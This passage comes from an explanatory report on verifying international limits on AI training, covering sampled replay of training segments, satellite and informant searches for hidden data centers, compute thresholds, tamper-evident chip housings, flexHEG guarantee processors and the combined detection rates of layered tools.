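*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on using these methods to slow AI development, similarly estimates that current prototypes leave about 1% of outputs unexplained. It argues that replay would have to reduce this share below 0.01% to slow training substantially. At that level, the site with 200,000 GPUs could leak at most about 0.7 megabits per second, so leaking a terabyte would take more than four months.

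The essay's other acceptable alternatives are proof that declared work accounts for over 95% of the operator's computing, or wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. According to a later note, however, some of the measures are probably workable, and researchers might build prototypes within months.

The most direct remedy is to remove the rounding differences. Many systems already give identical results when the chip type, software and group of requests are the same. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that keeps results identical even when the group of requests changes, supposedly with little loss of speed. If operators had to use such software and log the conditions of each job, the verifier could demand an exact match.

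To check for an exact match, the verifier needs the same type of chip as the operator, or a program that reproduces that chip's results to the last digit. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the verifier could use chips of that type that it doesn't trust, as long as taps control everything that goes in and out of them. Every hardware error would also count as a mismatch, so the two sides would need a way to tell a few random errors from a pattern.

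### How many segments to replay

Replaying everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier replays a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of the operator's segments are false and the verifier replays k of them. Each replay has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true segment, and all k do so with a probability of about (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

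P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

A hypothetical training run lasts 90 days on 10,000 chips. The operator divides it into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes each, and 1% of the segments are false. Replaying 100 segments would give a 63% chance of catching at least one false segment, and replaying 299 would give a 95% chance. As with chips, the number of replays needed hardly depends on the total amount of work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records.

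The 299 segments contain 3% of the original computation. Replaying them on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would take about 27 days. If the operator divided the same run into a million shorter segments of about 8 seconds each, replaying 299 of them would take less than seven hours. But the operator would then need to store a million snapshots. At one terabyte each, they would take up almost as much space as the year of boundary traffic from 100,000 GPUs.

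The formula assumes that every replay gives the right verdict. If the tolerance is so wide that half of the false segments pass, the verifier needs twice as many replays. If it is too narrow, honest segments can fail. With a 1% failure rate for honest segments, an honest operator would have a 95% chance of at least one failure in 299 replays, the same as the operator with 1% false segments. To keep an honest operator's risk at about 3%, the false-alarm rate for each replay would have to be around 0.01%.

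A single false segment might be enough to add some forbidden data to a permitted model. To be fairly sure of finding it among 10,000 segments, the verifier would have to replay nearly all of them, just as it would have to check nearly every chip to find a single missing one.

Even perfect replays cover only the work that the operator declared. To look for undeclared work, the verifier can add up the computing time the declared jobs needed and compare it with the computing time the cluster had available. If the jobs account for almost all of it, little time was left for anything else. If they account for only 70%, the chips may have been idle the rest of the time or training another model, and the verifier would need other evidence, such as power readings or tests of the chips' memory, to find out which.

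## Finding data centers that were never declared

Taps, replays and power meters work only at sites the verifier knows about. An operator with a hidden second cluster could pass all of these checks, so the verifier also has to search for undeclared data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for undeclared data centers might not have to continue indefinitely. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, only chips sold before the agreement could be in hidden data centers. The verifier would then need to search mainly when the agreement began. Without such tracking, new hidden sites could appear at any time.

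### What gives a data center away

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors. Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the site uses. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their statistical model used this to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Most estimates are rougher, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at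 a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

A verifier has many chances to notice a data center while it is being built. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. During that time, satellites can photograph the cleared land, the foundations, the steel frame, the roof and finally the cooling equipment.

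The study used such images to check claims about a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

Other evidence comes from electricity bills, purchases and people. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night, while a data center's use hardly changes. Data centers also need many specialised components besides chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking suppliers' public statements and private records. Every site needs people to build, equip and run it, and any of them might reveal that it exists.

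### What each method can show at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten assess these methods for data centers of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide them.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents uses about 100 megawatts. Its buildings, cooling equipment and substation are clearly visible in commercial satellite images. Its electricity use would stand out in a utility's records, and a project of this size involves many workers, suppliers and permits.

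A site with 10,000 AI chips uses about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect its cooling towers to reveal it. Such towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so they usually serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall towers next to a small building would therefore look unusual in a satellite image. An aircraft could photograph the site in more detail, but only with access to the airspace.

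The utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts but couldn't tell from the meter readings that AI chips were causing it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above this size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts.

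A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 megawatt and can use air-cooled chillers. These are long boxes also found on or beside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, so the data center would not stand out in a satellite image. An aerial photograph might make it somewhat easier to identify. Its power use would resemble that of a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange.

A site with 100 AI chips fits inside a 12-metre container. It needs only ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of US commercial buildings have. It would use about 100 kilowatts, similar to many mid-size businesses. An informant or a sales record could still reveal the site, but it employs few people and leaves few documents.

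Koopmanschap and Barten rate the methods as follows when there is no concealment:

| H100-equivalents | Satellite | Aircraft | Utility records | Informants and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | works | works | works | works |
| 10,000 | works | works | partly works | works |
| 1,000 | fails | partly works | partly works | partly works |
| 100 | fails | fails | fails | partly works |

If the operator actively conceals the site, they expect satellites, aircraft and utility records to be only partly effective at finding one with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and to fail for one with 10,000 or fewer. They conclude that a verifier can detect most unconcealed sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

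These sizes assume that each H100-equivalent needs about 1 kilowatt. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and Chinese chips need more power for the same computation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts for computing equipment and a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. A site with chips more efficient than the H100 could hold well over 10,000. Because sites are detected by their heat and power use, a detection limit in megawatts is easier to justify than one in chips. As chips become more efficient, operators will be able to fit more computing capacity below that limit.

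### The test behind the 10-megawatt limit

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one program, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed four smaller ones of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, one of which was a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large data centers were in the sample, so it is hard to know how much confidence a perfect score deserves. If there were only 10, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). If there were 50, it could be as low as 94%. Showing that the rate was at least 99%, with the same confidence, would take a perfect score on about 300.

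The evidence about small sites is even weaker. The four sites that the program missed were the only ones in the sample below 10 megawatts. With so few sites, its true detection rate below that size could still be as high as about 53%. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could become unreliable anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false-alarm rate either, and a verifier searching a whole country would need one. Suppose the country has a million buildings of a plausible size, and ten of them are hidden data centers. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the program would flag about 10,000 buildings that aren't data centers. With a rate of 0.01%, it would flag about 100, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The cooling-tower argument has the same problem. If 3% of a million smaller buildings have a cooling tower, looking for towers alone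 would leave 30,000 candidates, although many of those towers would be compact rooftop models.

Clymer's results also come from data centers that somebody had already identified, so they can't establish how often the program would recognise a site that its owner had tried to disguise.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single analysis. They add that a more determined search might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

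### Searching without an address

The Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation, concludes in a study that satellites are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding data centers at unknown locations. Even very large data centers can look too generic to identify unless analysts already know where they are, and the organisation describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. This doesn't necessarily contradict Clymer's result, because a program could recognise every large data center in a set of test images and still produce too many false alarms to be useful for searching a country.

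Cost is another obstacle for anyone without their own satellites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so buying images of the whole country once would cost around $144 million at the lowest price. The verifier could save a lot by leaving out deserts and mountains, but would have to repeat the search to notice new construction.

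Epoch AI usually starts a search with a lead from the news, a company announcement, a social media post or another database. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of newly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. They also found new Amazon and Microsoft data centers by chance while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio.

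This approach has worked well for large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a catalog of 13 US data centers at its launch in November 2025. Epoch AI has since expanded it to 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of more than 200 megawatts each. The catalog may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, so it provides almost no evidence about whether 10-megawatt sites can be detected.

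Epoch AI also describes Amazon's standard data center buildings, which are hard to reconcile with Koopmanschap and Barten's reasoning. They have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. A verifier relying on visible cooling equipment might overlook such a building even if nobody had tried to hide it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

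Heat-sensing satellites might help find undeclared data centers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests studying data centers with thermal images, which could reveal warm roofs, chillers and substations. This is a proposal for future research, so the study gives no detection rate. One commercial heat-sensing satellite, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 and can distinguish details 3.5 metres across.

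Aerial photography has already exposed one company's undeclared equipment. In 2025, a hired plane photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, although xAI had permission for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. But the location of Colossus was already public, and a rival state could refuse to let such a plane fly over its territory.

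### When the operator hides the site

No published test measures how often a verifier would find a data center that a government was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of concealment is very uncertain, though they expect a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents to be hard to hide. There are enough untraced chips for several sites of that size.

Utility records cover only the power that utilities supply. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might be able to power a large hidden data center without using the public grid. A verifier would then have to look for the power source.

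Sensors that measure vibration, sound or electromagnetic signals might pick up the equipment in an underground data center. Because they have to be nearby, they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Scher and Thiergart add that these methods may not distinguish a data center from other underground construction.

Hidden chips could also be inside a declared data center, where cooling equipment and high power use are expected. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that buildings don't contain hidden rooms. The verifier could also compare the site's total cooling capacity with its declared chips, but Epoch AI's typical error factor is 1.4. With an error that large, tens of thousands of extra chips could go unnoticed at a site with 100,000 declared chips.

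*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a wealthy state could conceivably train a frontier model underwater, but that construction and maintenance would probably expose the site. It also concludes that a data center would be easier to hide on land.

### The gap between the limit and proposed rules

Some proposed agreements would require a verifier to find clusters much smaller than the satellite limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would require monitoring of clusters with the capacity of 16 H100s or more, which is 1/625 of that limit.

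The draft would also ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ of them.

The time a hidden cluster would need to reach such a limit depends on its number of chips, the speed of each chip, and the share of that speed it achieves in practice (its utilisation):

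time = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them would do 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three days.

Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals that would ban training above a fixed amount. One sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and two, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, set it at 10²⁷. The same calculation gives these times:

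| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |

These times may be too long by a factor of two. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast.

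If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, satellites are nearly good enough, at least against operators who don't conceal their sites. A cluster just too small for satellites to detect would take about eight years to reach that limit, and by then its chips would be badly out of date. To get there much sooner, an operator would need a site with around 100,000 H100s, or several smaller sites working together.

Satellites would miss many clusters that could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, in a building that would look like an ordinary hotel or supermarket from above, could break the limit in a month. Even 100 H100s in a container could do it in less than a year. To rule out any violation that takes up to a year, the verifier would have to find every hidden cluster of about 80 H100s or more, which is 125 times smaller than the smallest cluster satellites can detect.

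The draft's 16-chip threshold provides a further safety margin, because 16 H100s would take about five years to break the ban. The margin would shrink if chips became faster or if operators combined several small clusters.

A site with 10,000 H100s is large enough to see in satellite images, but it can exceed the lower limit in three days. The verifier would have to find it during construction or chip installation, because a satellite image taken after training began might arrive too late. A prohibited model already trained there would remain usable after inspectors shut the site down.

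Koopmanschap and Barten expect the problem to get worse as algorithms improve and the limits in agreements have to be lowered. Each reduction would make smaller hidden sites matter, and they think the search for hidden sites would fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared sites did.

### Informants and intelligence agencies

The verifier would depend mainly on people to find sites too small to recognise from above. The draft treaty suggests interviewing researchers, data center operators, hardware sellers and the technicians who install cooling systems. Scher and Thiergart think verifiers could use such human sources within a year, since the methods need no new technology.

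The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know about the site. If each person independently has a 1% chance of coming forward, the chance of at least one report is about 87% for a project involving 200 people and about 10% for one involving 10. A hidden site of 100 H100s might need no more than 10 people to run it, so informants are less useful for finding small sites, where the verifier needs them most.

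The probability for each person would also vary by country. According to the draft treaty, whistleblowers can be expected to come forward because states would probably sign such a treaty only when many people were already worried about AI. That seems plausible for a company in an open society, but a government running a secret project could choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, for reporting secret projects. These would reduce the risk to informants but not remove it.

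Intelligence agencies could look for undeclared projects without waiting for someone to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests they could first identify people and organisations likely to do forbidden research, then use spies, intercepted communications, and financial records of chip rentals or hiring. Past searches for secret weapons programmes used similar methods. But the paper says AI projects would probably be harder to find, because data centers and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and some AI research needs relatively few chips.

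Intercepted traffic probably wouldn't reveal the training itself. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heavy, distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, while external traffic is modest and irregular. An agency might learn more from messages between the people involved, such as a request to a supplier or a complaint about a delay.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how often these methods find hidden data centers, and the agencies may not know either. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that combining independent methods helps. If satellites had a 30% chance of finding a hidden site and informants independently had a 50% chance, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them would find it. But the two chances may not be independent, since a government that carefully disguises a building will probably also choose its staff carefully.

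Human sources can also raise false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, unreliable informants contributed to the mistaken belief that the country had weapons of mass destruction. A verifier would therefore want to check a tip before accusing anyone, ideally by visiting the site.

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which the verifier can demand access to a site it suspects. A quick response would matter most for the smallest sites, because an operator could drive a data center in a single container away overnight but would struggle to empty a 10-megawatt one in a few days.

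## Protecting the instruments and combining the tools

Inspectors visiting a suspected site can bring their own equipment and take it home the same day, but the instruments that monitor a declared data center have to stay for months in a building that the operator owns and staffs. Telemetry, power probes and network taps are useful only if their readings remain genuine under those conditions.

### What telemetry needs

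Rahman and Tajdari assumed that the operator couldn't falsify the readings their classifier used. They list three safeguards that would make this assumption true:

1. **A protected read path.** The monitoring program has to get the readings from a source that the operator can't alter. Otherwise, the operator's software could return invented numbers.
2. **Signed transmission.** The GPU signs the readings with a key stored in its hardware, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier. As in a location check, each message also has to answer a fresh random number, so that the operator can't resend old readings.
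3. **Verified monitoring software.** The machine has to prove that it is running the approved classifier. Otherwise, the operator could install one that labels everything as inference.

All three are necessary. For example, if the operator can change the readings before the GPU signs them, the verifier will receive false numbers with a valid signature.

The third safeguard depends on secure boot, which prevents a chip from running any basic software that lacks an approved signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that some physical attacks can defeat it. Petrie and Aarne think the security features in existing chips may be good enough for domestic regulation, since a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break them. They don't expect those features to stop a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted access to the hardware.

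Baker and colleagues call the track record of such features mixed at best. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Software updates can fix some flaws, but not those in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Housings, seals and cameras

A verifier can also enclose the chips in a protective housing. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. A tamper-resistant housing makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. A tamper-evident housing lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack happened, but doesn't stop it. A tamper-respondent housing reacts to an attack, for example by deleting the chip's secret keys. A tamper-proof housing is one that no relevant attacker could get into.

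Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper-evident housings are enough for verification, because such housings would expose tampering with a large number of chips. They suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use. Data centers already have security cameras, but Baker and colleagues would want tamper-evident ones that inspectors check on site.

Some Cold War seals can apparently be broken without a trace, but an operator hiding a large training run would have to break many seals. Suppose the operator has opened 5,000 of 100,000 housings, and inspectors examine 100 at random. Even if they recognise an opened housing only half the time, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. As with replica chips, this assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent.

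Banks and governments protect secret keys with small processors that have stronger housings. In April 2025, four such devices had the highest rating under the US government's certification scheme. Petrie and Aarne know of no public report that anyone has broken them, but they think governments probably could. The cost per device is unknown but matters a lot. If opening a housing undetected cost $10,000, opening 5,000 would cost $50 million, which a government that wanted a secret frontier model could afford.

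These housings would also need redesigning for AI chips. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the housing, and every opening gives an attacker a possible way in. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and that nobody has extensively tested anti-tamper methods on chips like those used for AI training.

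A housing around a whole rack would be quicker to develop than one for each chip, but repair staff would have to open it more often. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which 0.45% of GPUs needed replacing each year. At that rate, a rack of 72 has about a 28% chance of needing at least one replacement within a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working after a few failures.

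Housings that react to tampering can also give false alarms. If a site had 10,000 housings and each gave one false alarm every ten years on average, the site would have nearly three a day. These would be a nuisance if the housings only deleted keys, and very expensive if they destroyed the chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, combines a protective housing with a small computer that checks the AI chip's work. The British research agency ARIA commissioned Petrie, Aarne and colleagues to explore the design, which they describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

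The small computer, called a guarantee processor, sits inside the housing between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. It checks whether the work satisfies a rule and signs only the conclusion, for example that the operator trained a model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier doesn't learn the exact amount of compute or see the model.

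To establish such a total, the processors have to add up work from many chips without counting any of it twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each processor kept a single running total, B's processor would report 3,000 and A's would add this to its own 2,000, making 5,000 when the chips had done only 3,000.

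In Petrie and Aarne's design, every message instead carries a list with a separate count for each chip that contributed. A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

The count would still be too low if the operator entered the results of earlier training as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors check where large inputs came from, or that the processor delay those inputs for months so that linking several runs takes too long.

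The design lets the parties update the rules after installation, but an update would take effect only if enough parties signed it. The parties could also let the processor block forbidden work, which would prevent violations as well as detect them. But a state may be much less willing to accept a device that can stop its chips than one that only reports on them.

In April 2025 there was a prototype that measured power, but no complete flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne give these estimates:

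| Goal | Expected time |
|---|---|
| A tamper-evident housing for existing data centers | 1–3 years |
| Deployment of the full system, if it fits easily into existing hardware | 2–4 years |
| Guarantee processors built into new chips, which then replace older ones at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 years |

The last estimate is one to four years to change the leading chip designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier work. Even if chip makers had started in April 2025, they would finish at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 because companies plan to build many data centers before 2030.

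They therefore favour modifying the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Operators can replace this card without replacing the AI chips. A processor on the network card would observe less than one built into the chip. It could also read the chip's memory, but an attacker might be able to falsify what it reads.

Petrie and Aarne think a major independent project would cost $10 million to $100 million. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware-based mechanisms more generally.

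### Getting rivals to trust the same device

An American verifier might suspect that a Chinese-made sensor would conceal violations. A Chinese operator might suspect that an American-made one would send out its data or sabotage its chips. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides vet each device together:

1. They agree on one design that is as simple as possible, and publish it.
2. Both watch the devices being made and assembled.
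3. They scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart, to check that they match the design.
4. The operator physically limits how much the devices can send out, and what they can send.
5. The verifier puts the devices in tamper-evident housings and regularly inspects a random sample.

Petrie and colleagues would also have experts from each side question the other's design decisions in detail, and would move production of the key parts to separate facilities under close supervision. They accept that an agreement might have to start with existing devices whose production nobody had monitored, and rely on inspections and intelligence while the two sides developed something better.

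Taking apart a sample of the devices protects the verifier better than it protects the operator. An operator would probably have to alter many devices to hide a large training run, so a fairly small sample would likely include one. But an operator worried about spying may fear a single altered device, and a 95% chance of finding that device among 10,000 would require destroying 9,500. Limits on what the devices can send therefore matter more to the operator than sampling does.

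Vetting also gets harder as devices get more complex. A power sensor can be very simple, but the computers that analyse its readings contain advanced chips, where hidden changes are difficult to find. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting a result only if at least two agree. One compromised processor then couldn't falsify a result, though two could. Rival governments might also struggle to agree on who should make the third processor. Cankaya and colleagues avoid that problem in their network gateway, where each side uses its own processor and can check what the other side's processor sends.

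Publishing a design makes it easier to trust but also helps an operator look for weaknesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could keep some of its methods secret, so an operator who defeated all the published ones still couldn't be sure of escaping detection. The secret methods couldn't include anything installed in the operator's building, since the operator would insist on examining it first.

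### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues organise the tools into six layers. A complete layer would check all four claims a verifier has to establish: that work is declared accurately, that the declared work is compliant, that known clusters hide no other work, and that no hidden clusters exist. In the technical layers, the main tool checks only some of these claims and needs supporting measures to check the rest.

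| Layer | What its main tool could verify | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Declared work is accurate and compliant; known clusters hide no other work | Chips that refuse to do forbidden work, in case there are hidden clusters |
| Network taps | Declared work is accurate; known clusters hide no other work | Tests of declared models on trusted computers; tracking of chips from the factory |
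| Power and other external sensors | Known clusters hide no other work | Replay of declared work, as well as the tests and tracking that network taps need |
| Whistleblower programmes | All four claims | Staff who know about a violation and will report it |
| Interviews with staff | All four claims | Staff who can't lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | All four claims | Sources inside the project or access to its communications |

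The three layers that rely on people could be ready first. In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and meet the verifier regularly in person. An employee who knew that a declaration was false could then tell the verifier. Many people could have such knowledge, since OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini names 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that the number of people involved could fall as AI takes over more of the work.

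The six layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Network taps and power sensors would both need vetted devices, secure housings and trusted computers for analysis, so a flaw in any of these could weaken both layers. Likewise, keeping the violation within a small, loyal team would weaken all three layers that rely on people.

Baker and colleagues list workload classifiers among 15 supplementary tools, along with satellite images and cameras, rather than among the six. They argue that knowing whether a chip is training or running a model isn't enough to establish any of the four claims. Rahman and Tajdari, however, present theirs as evidence for the layer built into AI chips.

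### How much two tools detect together

Suppose one tool misses 30% of a certain kind of violation and another misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same violation is:

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

Together they detect 94%, much more than either does alone. But both tools have to check the same claim. Searching for hidden clusters by satellite doesn't make it easier to catch a false training record.

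The calculation also fails if the tools share a weakness. Suppose both rely on readings signed with the same key, and there is a 10% chance that the operator has copied it and can defeat both. In the other 90% of cases, they miss 6% as before. The overall chance of missing a violation is then:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 0.154

This is more than twice the original 6%. Adding a third tool that uses the same key and misses 20% of violations would reduce the figure only to about 11%, and no number of such tools could bring it below 10%. A tool that misses half of all violations but doesn't depend on the key would reduce it to 7.7%. When choosing another tool, a verifier should therefore consider both its detection rate and what could defeat it.

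Tools can also fail together without sharing any equipment. GPU telemetry and an external power probe both detect physical traces of training, so a disguise that hides those traces from one may also work on the other. Whistleblowers are a better complement to either, because a disguise that works on a sensor doesn't affect what the staff know.

Rahman and Tajdari argue for layering because an operator has to evade every layer at once and spend resources on each evasion. Extra layers can also make the first ones harder to defeat. To tamper with thousands of chips, an operator would probably need engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them could report it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest connecting several anti-tamper systems so that each can set off the others, which would keep an attacker from studying and defeating them one by one.

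### False alarms and follow-up checks

Suppose the tool that misses 30% of violations has a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the one that misses 20% has a false-alarm rate of 2%. If their errors are independent, the result depends on whether the verifier acts on one alarm or waits for two:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First tool only | 70% | 3% |
| Second tool only | 80% | 2% |
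| Act if either raises an alarm | 94% | 4.9% |
| Act only if both raise an alarm | 56% | 0.06% |

Acting on any alarm catches more violations but also leads to more false accusations. With six tools that each had a 2% false-alarm rate, about 11% of honest operators would set off at least one alarm. Waiting for two alarms nearly eliminates false accusations but misses almost half of all violations.

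The verifier can instead use a cheap tool to decide where to use an expensive one. If ten of 1,000 sites were breaking the rules, a cheap tool with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about eight of them, along with about 50 honest sites. Inspectors would then visit about 58 sites instead of 1,000. If they recognised 90% of the violations at those sites and wrongly accused 1% of the honest operators, they would catch about seven violators and probably accuse nobody falsely.

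This procedure catches only 72% of violations, because inspectors never visit the two violators that the cheap tool missed. If inspectors visited some unflagged sites at random, an operator who fooled the cheap tool could no longer be certain of escaping inspection. These visits would also help the verifier estimate how many violations the tool misses.

A tool that an operator can evade may still be useful, because evading it can expose the operator to other tools. For example, Baker and colleagues note that hiding a data center underwater might require a specialist company, whose employees could report it.

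The procedure fails if the operator can refuse the follow-up check. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could presume a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear verification, or that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. A state that expected many false alarms would find such a rule hard to accept, since each one would give a rival a reason to demand entry.

### Testing the whole system

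Baker and colleagues' case for combining the layers is a reasoned estimate based on published research and 18 expert interviews. They outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but in July 2025 many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. They expected that operators could get around the technical layers until research progressed substantially. Later experiments tested telemetry, power probes and replay separately, so they did not measure a detection rate for a combined system.

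They recommend starting with pilot projects, perhaps at AI companies that volunteer. Skilled attackers, such as intelligence agencies or entrants in an international competition, would then try to defeat the resulting devices before anyone mass-produced them. Petrie and colleagues add that even a few prototypes would be enough for a joint exercise between states, such as testing an AI model without revealing it to each other.

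An exercise could also test whether different tools miss the same violations. One team would hide 100 training runs among a data center's ordinary work, and another would look for them with two tools, one that misses 30% of such runs and one that misses 20%. If the misses were independent, about six runs would escape both tools. If the weaker tool also missed every run that the better one missed, 20 would escape.

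The same exercise could easily overlook a shared signing key. If the attackers only disguised their training, the result might look excellent, even though copying the key could let all 100 runs escape detection. The organisers would therefore have to let the attackers attack the keys and housings too, with about as much time and money as a government would have.
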